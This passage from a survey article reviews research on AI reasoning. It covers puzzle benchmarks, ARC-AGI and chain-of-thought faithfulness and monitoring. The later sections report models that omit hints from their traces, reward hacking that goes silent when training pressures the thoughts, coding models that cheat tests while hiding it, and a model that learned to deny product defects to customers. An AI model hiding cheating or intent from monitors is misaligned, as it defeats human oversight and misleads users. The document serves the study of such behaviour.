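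| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a pile | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models scored higher. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, even with many attempts.

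Claude's traces also changed with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it explored wrong solutions before finding a correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solutions and often stuck with an early wrong one.

Thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they began to use fewer, although they were still well below their token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues call this a scaling limit in the models' reasoning.

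They also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the standard recursive method, so the model only had to follow the steps. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was to try each legal move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution in text. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that models had trouble executing a known method.

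### What the critics got right

Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued in the reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. Writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move. The last two columns of the table below show how often a model would get the whole list of moves right if it made each move correctly 99% or 99.9% of the time.

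| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Whole list right, at 99% per move | Whole list right, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Nearly 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

With 15 disks, the answer is five times as long as the 64,000-token limit, so failing is not evidence about a model's reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain failures with 8 disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrite the full list at every step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where they failed. With the corrected count, the limit is 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes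 that the models fail well before that.

Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This could explain part of the fall in token use. Training may also teach models to stop early, as in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments with token caps. Neither explains why models made illegal moves. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50.

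The percentages in the table are a more serious problem for the original interpretation. A model that is 99% reliable on every move would solve most five-disk puzzles but very few eight-disk ones, even though it handles each move in the same way. Each new disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so accuracy will drop steeply in any system that makes occasional mistakes, and the drop does not show that the model has switched from reasoning to something else.

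Shojaee and colleagues answered that R1 still failed at 8 disks when they turned off random sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one. Their better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet failed before move 50 with 12.

The first version of the study mistakenly counted as failures the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

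Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution, instead of writing out the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew the method, but they may have recalled the program, which is a few lines long and a standard exercise for students. Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed code for this reason.

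### What later reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer came near the output limit, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also used fewer tokens per request when the puzzle became too hard. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse but kept using many tokens, moving disks legally back and forth without making progress, which shows that token use doesn't always fall when models fail.

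The results on River Crossing were very different. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and it usually solved the small two-person version. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and these two trips can repeat until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. No actor is ever apart from their agent. Still, the result shows that a model can write a long correct sequence when each step is easy, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

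In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) reran Tower of Hanoi with up to 8 disks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. Accuracy again fell to nearly zero, although no answer hit the token limit. They then let two of the models make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models did worse this way because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

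Their models saw the full history of moves at every turn. *LEAD* (2026) describes an alternative called atomic decomposition, in which each prompt contains only the current position and asks for a single move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into tiny steps and corrects errors by voting. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A language model can thus supply every move of a very long solution if other software keeps the steps small and catches the errors.

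Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the mistakes. At each step of a repetitive task, the model has to attend to a few relevant tokens among many similar ones. It does so slightly imprecisely, the imprecision builds up over the text, and once it crosses a threshold the model writes a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the formula reduces to:

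accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (r c²) )

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The curve stays flat and then falls, much as it does in the puzzle experiments. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with two Gemini 2.5 models and R1. Across some 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the data well, and better than one that assumes a constant error rate, but it failed completely on one task. A good fit doesn't prove that imprecise attention causes the errors.

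Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty than older ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Performance still dropped sharply on harder levels, most of all between the third and fourth, and models that did well on one puzzle did not necessarily do well on another. GPT-5 Pro passed every level of a logic puzzle that most of the other models failed by level 3, but it failed Tower of Hanoi at level 4, which DeepSeek V3.2 passed.

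Utsho and colleagues take the sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually. But the formula for compounding errors in their own paper predicts a sudden drop in either case. The uneven results across puzzles support their view better.

The Apple study still supports the narrower claim that reasoning models working in text alone lose accuracy on long exact procedures well before they run out of tokens, even when they have the procedure. The size at which this happens depends on the model and the puzzle, and these experiments do not show that it is a fixed limit on reasoning.

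### New circuits, with and without code

Well-known puzzles leave open whether a model that writes the right program has worked it out or remembered it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided this with randomly generated problems. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

Each problem has a hidden rule that turns a row of bits into a 0 or 1. The rule adds up a list of terms and outputs 1 if the total is odd. Each term is the product of a switch bit and three of 12 data bits. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example rows, and has to find the three data bits in the next term. If the known terms add up to an odd number in some row but the output is 0, the missing term must be 1, so its three data bits must all be 1 in that row. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random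 guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

The more terms the model already has, the more arithmetic is needed, but the reasoning stays the same. About half the known terms are switched on in any row, which gives the approximate number of products in the second column.

| Known terms | Products to work out over all 32 rows | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
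|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 2,000 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 4,100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Both models used high reasoning effort. Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors.

These models wrote programs that solved problems they had not seen, so they could evidently work out the method, but they could not reliably carry out thousands of small steps in their own traces. Koplow and colleagues tested execution separately from knowledge of the method on smaller Qwen models. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers left the working program in view, turned off code execution and asked for the next step. The models got at most 0.4% right, and three chances to revise did not help.

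This answers part of Apple's objection to tools, because running code here does more than retrieve a stock solution. Cancelling known terms and testing the remaining candidates is still ordinary programming, though, and a harder test would require a less familiar method.

### A small model outside its training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment with fully controlled training data, and then changed the test problems in three ways.

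Suppose a model has learned to reverse four letters and then double the last one, writing out each step. Changing the task would mean asking for a new combination of operations, changing the length would mean using five letters or extra steps, and changing the format would mean wording the question differently. Chain of thought worked on problems like those in training and broke down as the test problems became less similar to them, which is why the title calls it a mirage.

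The experiments show that a model can learn to write convincing steps without learning a method that carries over to new problems. They are much weaker evidence of where a large model would fail. A small model trained on one artificial task learns from a single way of wording a question, while a large model's training data contains millions. Which combinations count as new also depends on training. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught a model to apply longer chains. The failures of large models should therefore follow gaps in their training data more closely than the difficulty of the problem. Claude solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

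### ARC-AGI

The best-known tests of unfamiliar problems are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

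When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists later scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Much of the gain depends on what the software keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long conversations.

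| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept between turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort helped a great deal with only notes available, apart from occasional dips at low effort, but it made little difference with earlier reasoning available. Access to earlier work therefore seems to help more on these games than longer thought on each turn. The comparison can't isolate the value of the written reasoning, because the set-ups also differ in how they handle long conversations.

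The scores are strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat familiar solutions. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. However, developers had six months between the launch and these results to train on similar games, and ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

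ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on a private test set, up from last year's winning score of 24.03%. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, so the scores do not measure chain of thought alone.

### From olympiad gold to open problems

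Results in mathematics seem to suggest stronger reasoning than the puzzle failures do. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. An olympiad proof may be only a few pages long, but finding it takes an idea that the problem does not supply. Tower of Hanoi requires a long run of perfect moves but no new idea, so a model can succeed at one and fail at the other.

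By the summer of 2026, models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. But the official ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 at the time was 7.78%. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations, so the low figure was partly due to the test software.

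On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, solving a Millennium Prize problem. Koplow and colleagues cite the result as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those they trained on.

This rules out reading the Apple study as evidence that AI systems cannot get through long, difficult reasoning. But the system also had many agents and a proof checker, so it is much harder to tell how much chain of thought, self-reflection or budget allocation contributed. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so the model does not have to judge its own work reliably. Many agents can pursue different ideas, and only one has to succeed, as with pass@k. They can also divide a long argument into parts, as the million-move Hanoi system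 did. Measuring how much the individual traces contributed would require rerunning the same system with shorter thinking or without revision.

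## Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what produced its answer, even when the model has evidently done some reasoning, as in solving an olympiad problem. Researchers test this by changing the prompt to see whether the change's influence on the answer appears in the trace, or by changing the trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

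### Two early experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice reasoning questions after a few solved examples. In one version of the prompt, the right option in every example was (A). The models chose (A) more often on the real question, and such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the bias, only one mentioned the bias. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the experiment rules out the simple picture that the question shapes the written reasoning and the written reasoning alone determines the answer.

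Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning traces of Claude models. They cut a trace short and made the model answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, or had a model reword the steps. Rewording made little difference to accuracy, so the models did not seem to store useful information in their exact wording. The effect of the steps varied greatly by task. The trace changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the questions in one set of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% in three of the eight question sets tested.

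A trace that makes no difference to the answer isn't necessarily misleading. On an easy science question, the model may be able to answer without writing a trace, and the trace may still give a correct explanation. Both experiments also used models that predate o1 and had no reinforcement learning on long traces.

### Scoring a hint

The standard test of whether reasoning models mention an influence comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, with and without a hint that pointed to one option. Of the six kinds of hint, one gave a user's or expert's opinion, one presented the option as the model's earlier choice, and one marked the option with a visual pattern. The other three put the answer in data attached to the question,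 in the code of a supposed grading program, or in a message about unauthorised access to the system.

Suppose the rectangle problem from the first section is now multiple choice, and the correct area, 40, is option C. In the hint, a professor says the answer is D. The pair of answers counts toward the score only if the model switches to D.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Does the trace mention the hint and rely on it? | Score |
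|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | Either | Not counted, because the answer did not change |
| D | D | Either | Not counted, because the model had already chosen D |
| C | B | Either | Not counted, because the model did not follow the hint |
| C | D | Yes | 1 |
| C | D | No | 0 |

The raw score is the average over the counted pairs. Some models would have switched to D by chance, so Chen, Benton and colleagues divide the raw score by

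α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

Here n is the number of options, p is how often the model switches to the hinted option, and q is how often it switches to some other option. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the other two options 40 times. That is an average of 20 random switches for each of those two options, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably random too, and α is 0.9. If 45 of the 200 traces mention the hint, the raw score is 22.5% and the corrected score is 25%.

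Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% for mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

Chen, Benton and colleagues then tested whether more reinforcement learning would raise the score. They trained the model on hard mathematics and coding, rewarding correct outcomes. The score at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA in relative terms, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

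### How much the score depends on the test

*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times. A Claude Sonnet 4 judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. For R1, the rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. *Lie to Me* suggests that the difference may come from its more explicit hints, its broader definition of acknowledgment or changes to the R1 service.

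The choice of judge matters almost as much as the choice of model. The Sonnet judge checked whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining traces to three other models.

| Model | Sonnet judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
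| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with the first method and top with the second. The hint often appeared in its reasoning, but not always as a reason for its answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the hint wording and the scoring rule.

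How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints about a grading program or unauthorised information in almost 80% of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer they had supposedly given earlier in 35.5%. The number of parameters a model uses per token barely predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

A keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *Lie to Me* interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning mentions the hint. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

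### Contradictions without a hint

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The arguments did not mention the preference for yes or no that seems to have caused the contradiction.

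GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers on 13% of the question pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The rate was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The same Claude model failed to mention three-quarters of the hints it used, so a model that often omits hints in a test is not necessarily inventing most of its everyday reasoning afterwards. The contradiction test, however, misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

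### Hints that are too easy to need writing down

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is D" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that such omissions are weak evidence about reasoning that a model can only do in writing. It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A plan to sabotage a task is probably complicated enough that the model would benefit from using the scratchpad.

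To test the argument, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer outright, while others required a calculation or the solution to a brainteaser in an email. For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model gave to the right solution when it could not write any steps. METR classed the clue as trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three Anthropic clues that METR reused were trivial for every model tested.

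METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step in working out the clue. Suppose the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, and the trace attributes the numbers to a dream, then calculates 8 × 2 = 16 and 7 + 16 = 23. This trace fails the strict definition because it doesn't acknowledge the clue, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows how the model got 23.

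Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B were unreliable by the strict definition, even on hard clues. By the relaxed definition, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 traces where the model needed to write out its steps. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models often used a bare answer without mentioning it, but were more likely to mention a hint given as an equation.

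METR then gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, trace and answer, but not the prompt, and had it decide whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one, including 99% of those where the clue was so easy that the model didn't need to write out any steps. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where the model had solved the problem itself.

This is strong evidence that a trace can be informative while leaving out an important fact. In practice, though, the misbehaviour that developers want to detect is probably rare. If one trace in a thousand used a clue, a detector with these error rates would flag about 39 traces for each correct alarm. METR's models also usually ignored clues unless a special prompt encouraged their use, and that prompt may have made the models more likely to disclose it. The choice of problems may also have made detection easier, since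 the model could sometimes solve those in the no-clue group but never those in the other group.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* because, if a model needs written steps to do something, a monitor has a chance to read them. They recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods, since it will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. Their argument covers only what a model can't do without writing, and in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they advance. Even when a model needs the tokens, people may not be able to read them, as the proofs about coded steps showed.

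Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint score for another reason. They argue that a trace has to compress a huge parallel calculation into sequential text, so leaving something out makes it incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test on multi-step questions passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a good reason to call the hint score a measure of disclosure. But a reader who needs to know about the professor's note still won't learn about it from the trace if compression left it out.

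### A wider test of monitoring

Hints are only one kind of influence that a monitor might need to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They introduced the three kinds of monitorability test described in the first section. They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of true cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

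On this measure, a monitor that flags every case scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. METR's detector would score about 0.96.

The frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the trace did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer traces were usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes get similar performance and a more informative trace by replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort, though this uses more computation. OpenAI has since released much of the test suite and added results to the system cards of several models, including o3 and GPT-5, so that other developers can report comparable figures.

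OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* suggests why reinforcement learning can leave traces informative even when nobody rewards them for it. Training favors traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the useful thinking tends to be in the text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports that RLVR can improve monitorability, but suggests that this happens because the model settles into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training may reduce this gain in monitorability even when it improves performance. The study also found lower monitorability on harder tasks. This complicates the argument from necessity, because a model may depend on its trace to solve a hard problem and still write one that a monitor has trouble interpreting.

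### Finding the sentences that matter

Cutting or corrupting a trace shows that the answer depends on it, but not which part matters. To measure the effect of a single sentence, Bogdan and colleagues, in their study of the R1 family, stopped a trace just before the sentence and had the model write something different and continue to an answer, 100 times. They also had the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence, then compared the two sets of answers. If, for example, 30% of the first set and 80% of the second were correct, the sentence made a large difference.

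One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model tended towards the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote a sentence suggesting that it convert the number to decimal, after which it tended towards the right answer, 19. Across the ten problems studied, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and changed course usually mattered more than sentences that carried out a calculation. Once the model has decided to convert a number, the arithmetic that follows is fairly predictable.

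This qualifies the earlier finding that most self-checks leave the answer unchanged, because a few sentences can have a large effect even if the typical one has almost none. Having the model write each alternative also has an advantage over inserting a mistake by hand, because the new text is something the model might really have written.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* used a related method to measure how many traces contain at least one passage that clearly affects the answer. A passage counted if adding it changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. Such passages appeared in 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on GPQA Diamond, but in only 15% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on a set of ethical judgments. In the remaining traces, the model may have been nearly certain from the start, or many small steps may each have shifted the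 probability slightly. The method can't distinguish either case from a trace that had no effect.

*Thought Branches* (2025) used resampling to study the effect of hints that don't appear in the trace. It found that a hint gradually nudged one sentence after another toward the hinted option, rather than producing one badly illogical step, changing how the model first framed the question, or changing how it weighed the evidence at the end. The sentences already written continued to push the answer that way after the hint was removed from the prompt. In such cases, the answer does depend on the trace, but the trace doesn't show why its arguments lean in one direction.

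### Training on traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues asked whether a trace must be correct to be useful in training. One of the colleagues, Kambhampati, was the referee who had questioned DeepSeek's claims about reasoning. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze, followed by the path. A* follows exact rules, so a program could check every line of a model's trace as well as its final path.

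Models trained on correct records found many more paths than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. Models trained on records unrelated to the maze did about as well as those trained on correct records, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

The maze experiment shows that an improvement from training on traces does not prove that the model uses their meaning. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the network more positions to compute at, as dots did in the work of Pfau and colleagues, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

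The maze result is much weaker evidence about whether R1 uses its traces. The maze models had never learned a language, so any meaning in their traces came from one narrow task. A model pretrained on ordinary text already associates "the width is 5" with the calculations that usually follow. When Gandhi and colleagues prepared Llama for Countdown, examples filled with placeholder tokens did not help, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered.

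### When training rewards the trace itself

OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not train o1's traces to please users or comply with its policies if it wanted to use them for monitoring. Google has since published a measurement of what such training can do, in its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward process could see the model's thoughts. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

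During the run, solution features that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of cases in which the model's trace contained no sign of the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number visible in the trace would fall from 89 to 80, while the number of silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the visible ones would wrongly conclude that hacking had fallen by about a tenth.

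Google also examined a comparable run after removing access to the thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the thoughts caused the decline. This was still one small run with one comparison, so the percentages may not apply to full-scale training. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, had found that a little training against a monitor can improve behaviour, but that too much teaches a model to hide its intent while still cheating.

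Rewarding the trace does not always make it misleading. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that traces stayed readable in some experiments and became misleading in others, and proposes a framework for predicting which will happen. The two rewards in Google's run probably conflicted. If cheating raises the score for the answer and mentioning it lowers the score for the trace, the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's traces in one language did not conflict with its reward for the answer, since a model can do the same mathematics in different languages.

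### Training for informative traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, proposes rewarding a trace for how much it reveals about the output, without showing the trace to a monitor. The method builds on *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, in which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that a monitor can learn something from a trace only if the trace and the output share information beyond what the prompt already gives. Even then, the information may be in a form that the monitor can't use.

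Training samples n traces for a prompt x, each with its own output. The reward for trace zᵢ, with output oᵢ, is:

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) · { log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ] }

The first term measures how likely the output is after its own trace, and the second measures how likely it is on average after all the sampled traces, including its own. Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other traces. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the probability is 0.3 after every trace, the reward is 0, because swapping the traces makes no difference.

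The training also caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that the model mainly improves the least informative ones. It penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning, which would make the trace informative to the model but not to a reader.

The researchers tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other training had taught it to write programs that cheated to pass the visible tests, and to leave the cheating out of its traces. Another was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to conceal product defects from customers.

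| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: programs that pass hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating programs caught by the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: responses that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials caught by the monitor | 39.5% | 93.1% |

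Longer traces do not explain the coding result. When the researchers rewarded length alone, traces became about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating programs. Most of the improvement came from the model switching to traces that already led to honest programs before the training, rather than from learning to admit cheating. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

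The method also partly repaired traces that other training had shortened. On GPQA Diamond, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. A language model scored these traces for completeness and readability, so the figures depend on how reliable its scores are.

The gains were smaller on models that had not been deliberately damaged. A 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation answered requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a monitor read part of each trace to predict whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the traces became shorter. Fewer traces contained a plan to comply that the model then failed to carry out, so the monitor read less misleading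 text. The answers did not become more dependent on the traces in these safety tests. The researchers have not yet established whether such gains persist after further training or in a model that is trying to avoid detection.

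## Evidence from the models' internal activity

Someone who reads a trace can't see a calculation that the model never writes down. Researchers look for such calculations in the model's activations.

### Reading and changing activations

At every position in the text, each layer's activations form a list of numbers, often thousands, written here as h. Individual numbers rarely have a single meaning, so researchers usually look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

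A probe is a small classifier that reads h and predicts something, such as whether the model's current answer is right. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may make no use of it.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

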